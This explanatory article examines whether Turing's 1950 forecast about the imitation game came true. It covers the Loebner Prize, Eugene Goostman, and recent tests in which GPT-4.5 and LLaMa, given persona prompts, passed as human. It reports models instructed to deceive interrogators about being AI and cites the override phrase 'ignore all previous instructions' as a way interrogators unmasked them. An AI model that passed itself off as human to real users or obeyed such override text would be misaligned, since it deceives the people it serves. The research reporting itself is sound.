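# Turing's 1950 prediction for the year 2000 and how it fared

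## What did Turing predict, and what would count as its coming true?

Alan Turing, a British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science in the 1930s, published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. He proposed to set aside the question "Can machines think?" and ask how well a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He called this the imitation game, though most people now call it the Turing test. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

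Readers have disagreed for decades about what that sentence commits Turing to. Some treat the 70 per cent figure as the threshold for passing his test. Others treat it as a guess about the pace of progress and find the standard for passing elsewhere in the essay.

### The rules of the game

Turing first describes a game played by three people, without a machine. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and must decide which is which. They type their answers so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he can say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to answer truthfully. She can warn the interrogator not to listen to the man,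 but this doesn't help because he can type the same warning.

Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when the game is played between a man and a woman, and he replaces "Can machines think?" with this question.

The interrogator may ask about any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. The sample answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100, which fits his later remark that a well-programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. The hidden players, whom he calls "witnesses", may boast as much as they like, but the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations.

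Turing was less careful about whom the machine should imitate. Since it replaces a man who is posing as a woman, some commentators conclude that the machine must pose as a woman too. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to the 1950 essay, thinks this unlikely. Later in the essay Turing gives the other witness's part to a man, and in 1952 he said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. On Copeland's reading, the purpose of the man-woman game is to supply the error rate against which to score the machine.

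The science writer Philip Ball notes in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?* that Turing described a whole series of such tests. In the 1952 version, a jury questions one witness at a time, sometimes a man and sometimes a machine. Experimenters now use both three-party and two-party tests. In a three-party test, the interrogator questions one human and one machine and must choose the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions one witness and must say whether it is human or machine.

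### The forecast, clause by clause

The forecast opens the sixth section of the essay, where Turing sets out his own beliefs before he answers objections. He expects that "in about fifty years' time", or around 2000, "it will be possible to programme computers" to play the imitation game well. Strictly, this is a claim about what would be possible, so it could be true even if nobody had done it. But near the end of the essay, Turing writes that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment.

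Turing predicted computers with "a storage capacity of about 10⁹". Elsewhere in the essay he counts storage in binary digits, so the figure comes to about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity he gives for the Manchester machine. On a strict reading, a program that plays the imitation game well but needs far more storage fulfils only part of the forecast. It seems fairer to treat the number as his estimate of the storage needed, which can be wrong even if his claim about performance is right.

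The phrase "an average interrogator" could mean a person of ordinary skill or the average result over many people. Turing had already imagined using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right, which favours the second reading, but he plainly wanted ordinary people as well, since he said in 1952 that the jury "should not be expert about machines". Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, sees some mischief in this choice, because a machine that fooled an ordinary person would needle critics who felt sure of human superiority. Turing did not say what the interrogators should know about the programs of their day, whether they may practise, or how many games would settle the matter. Their knowledge of programs matters a good deal, since people who have used chatbots for years know what to look for and most people in 2000 did not.

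This interrogator "will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of being right. The figure is a ceiling on the interrogator's accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), points out that some commentators have reversed it, reporting a prediction that machines would deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time.

Last, the verdict comes "after five minutes of questioning". Turing does not say whether the five minutes cover both witnesses or each of them. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave interrogators five minutes for both, in simultaneous conversations, and the median game contained eight messages. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that this halves the time for questioning the machine. When they let interrogators take as long as they wanted, games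 against a machine lasted 14 minutes on average and man-woman games 24. Five minutes is therefore short and probably favours the machine, although longer games in that study did not produce significantly more correct verdicts.

Two sentences later, Turing makes a second prediction. He expects "the use of words" and the views of educated people to change so much by 2000 that anyone could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This prediction is about how people talk, so no performance in the game could confirm or refute it. A poll is about the best way to check it, although Turing opens the essay by calling it absurd to settle whether machines think by a Gallup poll.

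### From 70 per cent to 30 per cent

In a three-party test with a forced choice, an interrogator who fails to pick the human has picked the machine. The machine's win rate, meaning the share of games in which the interrogator takes it for the human, is therefore 100 per cent minus the interrogator's accuracy. Accuracy of at most 70 per cent means a win rate of at least 30 per cent, the "30 per cent line" of many later discussions. An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person wins 50 per cent of its games, well above Turing's 30 per cent.

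Two-party tests are messier, because the interrogator can go wrong in two ways: by calling a machine human, or by calling a human a machine. Let *h* be the share of human witnesses whom interrogators call human, and *m* the share of machine witnesses whom they call human. With equal numbers of each,

accuracy = ½ × (*h* + 1 − *m*).

Interrogators' average accuracy is at most 70 per cent exactly when *h* − *m* is at most 40 percentage points. The score a machine needs therefore depends on how often interrogators recognise real people as human. If they recognise every human, the machine must convince them 60 per cent of the time. If they recognise humans only 60 per cent of the time, the machine needs to convince them only 20 per cent of the time, because they are then right about 60 per cent of the people and 80 per cent of the machines, which averages to 70 per cent.

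*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier two-party experiment in which humans were judged human only 66 per cent of the time. With that baseline, a machine meets Turing's figure if it is judged human 26 per cent of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) suggests that such low rates for humans reflect changing assumptions about AI. Humans are easy to identify when machines are poor, but people start to doubt them as they come to expect better machines.

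Copeland describes an older test, reported in 1980, of Parry, Kenneth Colby's computer simulation of a paranoid patient. It consisted of ten interviews, each with a single witness. The interrogators were wrong in five, and in four of those they mistook a human for the program. Their accuracy was 50 per cent, well under Turing's ceiling, even though Parry fooled an interrogator only once. Copeland regards this suspicion of human witnesses as a bias against the machine. It does lower the machine's score, but it also lowers interrogator accuracy, which is what Turing's forecast was about.

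The proportion of machines among the witnesses also matters, because if nine in ten were machines, an interrogator who always answered "machine" would be right 90 per cent of the time. To stop the jury from giving the same verdict every time, Turing specified in 1952 that they must sometimes face a real man. If a report says that 30 per cent of interrogators in a two-party test took a program for a person, we therefore can't tell whether the forecast's condition holds without also knowing how often interrogators correctly identified the humans and what proportion of the witnesses were machines.

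### A forecast or a pass mark?

Many writers have said that a machine passes Turing's test if it reaches the 30 per cent line. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, called a 30 per cent misidentification rate "Turing's criterion", and *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) treats 30 per cent as his original benchmark. This view has some merit, because the forecast contains the only numerical level of performance in Turing's essay, and he wrote of it as an experiment that somebody would one day run.

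The computer scientist Jim Gray makes a better argument in *What Next?* (1999), where he set the field the goal of a computer that wins at least 30 per cent of the time. He wrote that interrogators in the man-woman game seem to be right about 70 per cent of the time. If that were so, the two standards would coincide, because a machine that kept interrogators to 70 per cent correct would fool them as often as the man does.

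Temtsin and colleagues tested this claim in 37 man-woman games at a New Zealand university, with no time limit. Interrogators were right in 16 games, or 43 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 28 to 59). One small study in one place cannot settle the rate, but a 70 per cent success rate lies well outside the interval. If men deceive interrogators about half the time, a machine that deceives them 30 per cent of the time falls clearly short of making them err "as often".

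The text of the essay also suggests that Turing's percentage was a prediction rather than a standard for success. His standard, in the first section, is a comparison between two games and contains no percentage. The 70 per cent figure appears five sections later, among his personal beliefs about the future. Wellyanto and colleagues accordingly assign it to "a separate prediction", and Temtsin and colleagues say that the organisers of a 2014 contest misread a prediction as a scoring rule. Jones and Bergen changed their minds in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4*, where they call the 30 per cent benchmark arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it to define success. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) rejects the benchmark as too low and proposes 50 per cent for a three-party test. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) attributes the benchmark to later interpreters.

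The case against reading Turing's prediction as a pass mark is stronger. He predicted how well machines would play the imitation game by 2000, but he never said that a machine playing that well would have passed.

Setting the pass mark by Turing's own comparison requires running the man-woman game alongside the machine game, which few experimenters do. Jones and Bergen instead pass a system if its win rate is not significantly below chance, or 50 per cent. This shortcut seems acceptable because the 43 per cent measured in the man-woman game does not differ significantly from chance, though Temtsin and colleagues still recommend running that game because it is closer to Turing's idea. Using chance also has a statistical drawback, since an experiment may fail to find a difference simply because it was too small or too careless. Jones and Bergen therefore also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot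 from the 1960s, to check that their interrogators could identify a weak machine. Turing's forecast is easier to test in this respect because it sets a ceiling on interrogators' accuracy, and enough games can show that accuracy lies below it.

### "At least 100 years"

Turing gave a much later date in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a discussion broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 14 and 23 January. The other speakers were the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. After Turing described his jury test, Newman said it would be a long time before the machine could "stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

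The wording "at least 100 years" looks reliable, although no recording survives. The text in *The Essential Turing* comes from a script that nobody had checked against the broadcast version. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that the BBC's archive holds the final script, and quotes the same phrase. The speakers were reading prepared remarks, so the phrase is unlikely to have been a slip of the tongue.

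Proudfoot concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. Copeland thinks the 1952 remark concerns a more substantial kind of success, and restates it as a prediction that a computer will not make jurors err as often as a man imitating a woman does until at least 2052. On this view, the remark does not contradict the 1950 forecast, which allows five minutes of questioning and lets the interrogator be right 70 per cent of the time. Turing mentions no time limit for the 1952 test, in which the machine must take in "a considerable proportion" of the jury.

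This is plausible, but the fit is imperfect. "No questions barred" does not separate the two tests, because the 1950 game barred no topics either. And Newman asked when a machine would stand *any* chance, which sounds like a lower bar than 30 per cent. In a May 1951 broadcast, Turing also called it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was replying. That sounds close to full success by 2000, yet only eight months later he said a hundred years. Perhaps he had grown more cautious, or perhaps he was agreeing with Newman about a longer and tougher examination than the one he had pictured in 1951. It is unclear from the transcripts which. Neither possibility alters what he wrote in 1950, and an experimenter can test that claim by giving ordinary interrogators five minutes of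 questioning and checking whether no more than 70 per cent of their verdicts are correct.

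## Did any chatbot meet the forecast by 2000, or in 2014?

By 2000, there was already a yearly contest in which to check Turing's forecast. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded a prize for the program that seemed most human in typed conversation with interrogators, called judges. The entrants were chatbots, programs written to keep a conversation going, mostly by spotting keywords and returning stock replies.

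### The Loebner Prize

The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The prize committee, headed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, thought that no program had any chance in Turing's own game, so it limited each witness to a single topic announced in advance and required the judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges, members of the public with no special knowledge of computing, ranked the witnesses from least to most human, which decided the prize. They then drew a line in the ranking between those they took for machines and those they took for people. Equipment failures reduced the human witnesses from four to two and the time for each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven.

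Joseph Weintraub's program won $1,500 with the topic "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges rated it human. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that three judges mistook a woman who discussed Shakespeare for a machine, one of them because she knew too much about him. By his count, judges recognised the two human witnesses in 17 of 20 verdicts, or 85 per cent. The program's 50 per cent was 35 points lower, and any gap of up to 40 points keeps interrogator accuracy within Turing's ceiling. A program therefore arguably reached Turing's number nine years early, but only with ten judges who could not ask whatever they liked. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, both of his suggestions broke the rules.

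Shieber thought Loebner's whole contest was misconceived. He pointed out that whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic, and that it made the nonsense from Weintraub's program look deliberate. He also argued that a technology prize works only when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond current technology, as with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959 and won in 1977. He compared Loebner's contest to an imaginary yearly flying contest in Leonardo da Vinci's time. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first year, and everyone arrives the next year with bigger springs because nobody can invent the airfoil in twelve months. In 1992 the number of programs in Loebner's contest fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same approach.

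Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that people had discussed Turing's test for decades but nobody had formally tried it. He insisted on an annual award so that entrants would compete with one another instead of with somebody's idea of a perfect program. He thought a prize they could rely on left time for long-term work. He even defended the springs, arguing that early research on them might have made Mozart's mail coach journey to Vienna less painful.

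Shieber was more accurate about progress. Weintraub won four of the first five contests, and the prize drew few entrants from AI research. But Loebner also wanted the contest to measure the state of the art, which is more useful for checking a forecast.

The rules changed often. In 1995 the organisers lifted the restriction on topics, which Loebner called a "horrible rule" in a letter to Salon (2003). Conversations lasted five minutes per witness in 2003, at least twenty per pair of witnesses from 2004 to 2007, five per pair in 2008 and 2009, and twenty-five per pair from 2010. Scoring varied too. In 2003 nine judges marked each witness out of five, and ZDNet Australia's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* gives the best program's average as 1.928, between "definitely a machine" and "probably a machine". The best human averaged 3.867, which on that scale meant undecided.

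Loebner also offered $25,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation, and $100,000 for one that could handle sound and images as well. Nobody won either prize. The last contest, in 2019, had no hidden humans, and members of the public chatted with entries they knew were programs.

### The contest of 2000

Dartmouth College hosted the 2000 contest as part of a conference on the future of the Turing test. Judges spent about fifteen minutes with each of six programs and four people. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reports that the judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen. Asking what the letter M looks like upside down worked especially well. ALICE, a program by Richard Wallace, won the prize.

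Turing had predicted that judges would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. The mix of witnesses can't explain their higher accuracy, because a judge who always answered "machine" would have been right only 60 per cent of the time. Even if every mistake after five minutes was about a human witness, accuracy with equal numbers of people and programs would still have been about 89 per cent.

An average over six programs could hide one good one, but that seems unlikely here. The philosopher James Moor, who coordinated the event, told the student newspaper that it would be "a long, long time" before any program fooled someone after five minutes. He would hardly have said so if ALICE had just fooled three judges out of ten. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, Moor (2001) concluded that the results disconfirmed Turing's prediction.

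Turing predicted only that such a program would be possible, and a contest among mostly amateur entries cannot show that a large laboratory would have failed. Moor partly answered this objection by noting that AI research had no serious competitor in sight either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also says that the programs of the 1990s came nowhere near Turing's standard, and that fairly unsubtle questions exposed all of them.

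Turing's forecast did not come true by 2000. Shieber wrote in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that one could argue it came true some 35 years early with ELIZA, because people found its simple tricks so convincing. This seems too generous. Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and is trying to catch it, whereas ELIZA's early users mostly had no such task.

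### From Elbot to Eugene Goostman

The next serious attempt came in October 2008, when Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, and his colleague Huma Shah ran the Loebner contest at the University of Reading. In the final, each judge had five minutes to question a program and a person side by side. Elbot, written by Fred Roberts, fooled three of its twelve judges, or 25 per cent, and one more would have put it over 30 per cent. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, reported that no machine had reached Turing's figure. With only twelve judges, a 95 per cent confidence interval for Elbot's success rate runs from about 9 to 53 per cent, so the result is weak evidence of whether its true rate was above or below 30 per cent.

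Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, Warwick and Shah (2015) recall an Oxford philosophy professor who took part in the 2008 tests with his students. He published an article on how easily they had spotted the machines, but they had identified the witnesses correctly in only five of nine tests.

Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen developed Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy from Odessa. In 2012 Warwick and Shah staged a contest at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a wartime codebreaker. The program convinced 29.17 per cent of the judges that it was human, according to Shah's *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014).

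Two years later the organisers tried again at the Royal Society in London, on 6 and 7 June 2014. The second day was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Warwick and Shah (2015) describe the design in *Can machines think?*. Thirty judges each played five games, one with each of five programs, and each game paired the program with a different hidden human. The judge typed to both on a split screen for five minutes in total, knowing that one was human and the other a machine, and could raise any subject as long as the conversation stayed courteous. The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves without revealing who they were.

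At the end, the judge marked each witness as human, machine or unsure. Ten of the thirty judges did not mark Eugene as a machine, which gave it a score of 33 per cent. Elbot scored 27 per cent, JFred 20, Ultra Hal 13 and Cleverbot 7.

The next day the University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that Eugene had "managed to convince 33%" of the judges that it was human. Warwick said that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

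### What the thirty judges decided

Warwick and Shah's own account of the games does not support the word "convince". Only six judges marked Eugene as human, and the other four were unsure. The table compares each judge's verdicts on Eugene and the human witness.

| Verdict on Eugene | Human witness marked human | Human witness marked machine | Unsure about human witness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
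| Human | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine | 17 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

Only two judges identified the machine as the human and the human as the machine. Four marked both witnesses as human, although they knew that one was a machine.

These verdicts fall below Turing's 70 per cent ceiling under either of two readings of "the right identification". If a judge must label both witnesses correctly, 17 of 30 succeeded, or 57 per cent. Warwick and Shah mention this reading but prefer what they call a stricter one, in which only the verdict on the machine matters. Under that reading, 20 of 30 succeeded, or 67 per cent.

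Turing's interrogator, however, has to say which witness is which and cannot answer "unsure" or "both human". We can use the table to estimate roughly how Eugene would have done under that rule. Twenty judges rated the human witness more likely to be human than Eugene, three rated Eugene higher, and seven gave both the same verdict. If those seven had guessed at random, about 78 per cent of the judges would have chosen correctly, and Eugene would have won the other 22 per cent of games. Eugene could have reached 33 per cent only if all seven had guessed wrong.

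Even the organisers' own figure is imprecise, because it comes from only 30 games. For 10 successes in 30, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 51 per cent. A program with a true success rate of 25 per cent would score ten or more about one time in five. Chance could easily produce a rise from 25 to 33 per cent in groups this small, so the results from 2008 to 2014 are weak evidence of the "steady improvement" that Warwick and Shah saw in the best machine.

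### The objections and the replies

Many critics complained that Turing's forecast was being used as a pass mark. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, made this point in the college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, and called it "a great shame" that the press had reported a pass. Warwick and Shah concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction, but reply that he set no other measurable standard.

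They also deny that passing shows human-level intelligence, and they call Shanahan "just plain wrong" for linking the two. They say passing shows that a program can keep up its own version of human conversation for a few minutes. Much of the dispute was therefore about what "passed the Turing test" meant. The critics took it as a claim about intelligence, and Reading encouraged them to by talking of a historic milestone in artificial intelligence.

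Warwick and Shah note that Turing spoke of a jury in 1952, and they conclude that a dozen or so judges should be enough. That may be enough to award a prize, but Turing's forecast concerns the chance that an average interrogator is right, and thirty games are too few to distinguish a chance of 65 per cent from one of 75 per cent.

Steven Novella raised a more serious objection to Eugene's character in *Turing Test 2014* (2014), arguing that youth and foreignness excused the program's ignorance and odd answers and so made the test easier to pass. Veselov had said openly in Reading's announcement that Eugene's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Twenty years earlier, Shieber had called the same device "PARRY's finesse", after Colby's simulated paranoid patient, whose evasions psychiatrists could attribute to the illness. The whimsy of Weintraub's program excused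 its odd answers in the same way.

Warwick and Shah reply that a machine imitating a person needs some sort of character, and that in most of the ten successful conversations Eugene never revealed the basis of its own. The transcripts confirm the second point, but the disguise seems to have worked anyway. Of the six judges who marked Eugene as human, four thought it was a non-native speaker of English. Warwick and Shah (2016) mention in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* that the organisers had also warned judges to expect children and non-native speakers among the hidden humans. Judges could therefore attribute broken English and baffling replies to the speaker's age or first language. Turing's rules do not forbid such a character, and his own sample witness declines to write a sonnet, so this was hardly cheating, but it did make the result less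 informative about how well the program could converse.

The lack of time also helped the chatbot. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who served as a judge, told Shieber that delays in the system left time for perhaps four or five exchanges with each witness. Warwick and Shah defend the five-minute limit because Turing named that figure, and add that the technology of the day was not ready for longer tests.

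### Turing's wording and humanlike conversation

The Royal Society event came fourteen years after Turing's date, so it could not make his forecast correct, but it could still have shown a machine reaching the level he described. On Warwick and Shah's scoring, Eugene reached that level in its thirty games, because the judges' accuracy was 67 per cent and Turing's ceiling was 70. But their scoring depends on an "unsure" option that Turing's game lacks. Judging by the reconstructed forced choice, Eugene probably fell short, though thirty games are too few to be certain.

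The transcripts of Eugene's ten best results are not impressive as humanlike conversation. When one judge typed "greeting!", Eugene answered "Calm down, please." In all ten transcripts the program asks about the judge's job or home, often in identical words. These questions helped Eugene because they took up time and put the judge in the position of answering. Warwick and Shah think Eugene often seemed livelier than the human witnesses, some of whom gave short, dull replies, and they note that one of the judges it fooled was an expert on robotics.

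Eugene quickly failed when asked direct questions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, and it replied "Something between 2 and 4." It gave the same answer for an ant. Shieber reprints the exchange. Warwick and Shah object that people who chat with Eugene online already know it is a program, while a judge does not. That difference matters when measuring how often Eugene deceives people, but a person would know how many legs a camel has regardless of who asked.

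Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the judges, recalled in Communications of the ACM that there was no big party at the Royal Society when Warwick announced the result. Veselov did not claim that the result was a major advance in AI. "The program simply imitates a human, it doesn't answer trick questions," he said in RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014), adding that anyone who knew it was a robot could see this.

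## When did language models meet the forecast?

Language models first kept interrogators' rate of correct identification below Turing's 70 per cent in two-party tests in 2023, and by March 2025 they had done so in a three-party test, the kind his forecast describes. A large language model is a program that learns to produce language from vast amounts of text, so it composes each reply afresh, whereas the Loebner chatbots mostly gave stock replies. Nearly all the successes depended on a persona prompt, written instructions telling the model what kind of person to imitate and how to write.

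### The two-party tests of 2023 and 2024

AI21 Labs ran by far the largest test, as an online game in the spring of 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 1.5 million people played in the first month. In each game, a player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot running on GPT-4 or a similar model. Players were right in 60 per cent of games with bots and 73 per cent of games with people. With equal numbers of each, they would be right about 67 per cent of the time, just under the 70 per cent limit Turing predicted.

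Each side had time to send only four or five short messages in two minutes, and both sides were guessing at once. Some people also pretended to be bots, which lowers accuracy regardless of how well the bots perform.

Later that year Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, avoided most of these problems in a public test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* Games lasted up to five minutes, and one player only asked questions while the other only answered. In the 4,730 games they analysed, interrogators judged real people human 66 per cent of the time. For GPT-4 the rate was 6 per cent with the worst prompt and 49.7 per cent with the best, which told the model to be young, sassy, terse, bad at maths and careless about spelling. By the arithmetic for two-party tests, interrogator accuracy with the best prompt was about 58 per cent. This seems to be the first five-minute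 test in which a language model met Turing's number.

They repeated the test under tighter control in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Five hundred people recruited online each played one game. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent and real people 67 per cent, so the interrogators' accuracy against either model was below 60 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues note that in a further round with students, interrogators recognised the newer GPT-4o as a machine in only 24 per cent of 63 games.

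ELIZA, Jones and Bergen's baseline, passed for human in 22 per cent of its games in both experiments. Interrogators also judged so many real people to be machines that their overall accuracy works out at about 72 per cent, only two points above Turing's ceiling of 70.

### Early three-party tests

A two-party test is probably easier for the machine than a three-party test. Jones and Bergen (2026) point out in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that an interrogator with two witnesses can compare the machine directly with a real person, and knows that exactly one witness is a machine. Older models did poorly in two three-party tests.

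Restrepo Echavarria (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, found that ChatGPT-4 failed because interrogators thought its intellectual abilities exceeded a person's. They were right in nine of ten seven-minute games. According to Temtsin and colleagues, Restrepo Echavarria put the model's chance of passing at 0.98 per cent. That figure is instead the probability that exactly nine of ten random guesses would be right. Ten games are also weak evidence about Turing's forecast, because interrogators whose true accuracy was 70 per cent would get nine or more right about 15 per cent of the time. Marco Giunti (2025), in a reply also called *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes that the model failed.

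The evidence from Temtsin and colleagues is much stronger. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games (97 per cent), and the lower end of the confidence interval is 88 per cent. The games had no time limit, but interrogators were also right in all four that ended within five minutes.

The prompt may explain much of this. It instructed the model to use formal language, write at most two sentences, and seldom ask a question back, but also to make frequent grammatical mistakes. That is an odd way for a student to chat with a stranger, and nearly the opposite of how the slangy young people in Jones and Bergen's prompts were meant to write. The models and settings also differed, so comparing the studies can't show how much the prompt mattered.

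### GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1

The main evidence comes from experiments that Jones and Bergen released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant played eight rounds of a three-party test with a five-minute limit, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

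The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each used two prompts. The minimal prompt contained recent news, details of the game, a statement that the model was about to take a Turing test, and an instruction to make the interrogator believe it was human. The persona prompt also told the model to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models.

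| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, online participants | Win rate, all games | Interrogator accuracy, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

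With the persona prompt, both models score well above the 30 per cent threshold. Even the lowest result, LLaMa's 45 per cent against students, has a 95 per cent interval of about 36 to 55 per cent.

The results with the minimal prompt are less clear. Both models' rates are above 30 per cent in the pooled games but below it among the students. The interval for GPT-4.5's pooled rate is about 28 to 44 per cent, so its true rate could be above or below 30 per cent. If the minimal prompt is the fair one, these models roughly matched Turing's forecast, and whether they met it depended on who was asking the questions.

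ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 games against online participants. Two more wins would have put it over Turing's 30 per cent threshold, which shows how low that threshold is. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, a win rate not significantly below chance. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both met it with the persona prompt, but neither did so reliably without it.

### The dependence on a prompt

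Jones and Bergen deny that the need for a persona prompt undermines the result. Every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and a model with no prompt would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. A developer could also train the same behaviour into the model. They concede that, given only the minimal prompt, the models could not work out how to seem human.

This reply is good enough for Turing's forecast, because he expected people to program the machine for the game, and a page of English instructions is a very light form of programming.

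A newer test also removed most of the researchers' help by asking the model to write its own persona prompt. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports this test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, held in Finnish in May 2026. The model's prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, hesitates and sometimes forgets details. Thirty-six people each judged one game with no time limit, and the games took between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen final verdicts were right, sixteen were wrong, and three were too unsure to count. Counting those three as right would raise accuracy to only 56 per cent.

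Segersven and Henttonen had predicted the opposite before they began, because there is much less Finnish than English text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The model did have one advantage, because the software instructed it to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible clue.

### Short games and ordinary interrogators

Critics have also blamed the time limit. Jones and Bergen responded with another experiment in which every game lasted fifteen minutes. It included 205 online participants and 396 games, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent.

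Temtsin and colleagues object that the margins were narrower than in the five-minute games, and ask whether they would vanish with no time limit. LLaMa played in both, so it allows the cleanest comparison. Against online participants its win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent, a drop that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. The long Finnish games also count against the idea that time alone exposes the machine. Turing's forecast specifies five minutes, so it does not depend on what happens after an hour.

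Critics have a better case against the quality of the questioning. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for derailing language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few people thought of this. Asking about the weather or about human experiences worked worst. The students were harder to fool than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or places to eat lunch.

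Jones and Bergen reply that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted interrogators' accuracy. They leave it to future work to test interrogators who are experts, who get practice and feedback, or who are rewarded for accuracy. Their 2023 data suggest that such tests might turn out differently. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, interrogators did better if they knew more about language models or had played more games.

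One small experiment did pay participants for accuracy. In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, the interrogator and the human witness each received a bonus, doubling their pay, if the interrogator chose correctly after five minutes. Interrogators were right in 27 of 29 games when the model had no persona prompt, and in 22 of 31, or 71 per cent, when it had one. The paper presents this as a failure for the machine, though the model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is hundreds of times smaller than the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen tested. With the persona prompt, one more wrong verdict would have put accuracy below Turing's ceiling of 70 per cent. A bonus would have to improve interrogators' judgement enormously to raise accuracy against GPT-4.5 from 27 per cent to more than 70.

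Turing's forecast concerns an average interrogator rather than an expert, so this objection counts little against it. The objection is much stronger against the claim that people cannot tell these models from humans at all, because nobody in these studies trained the interrogators to do so.

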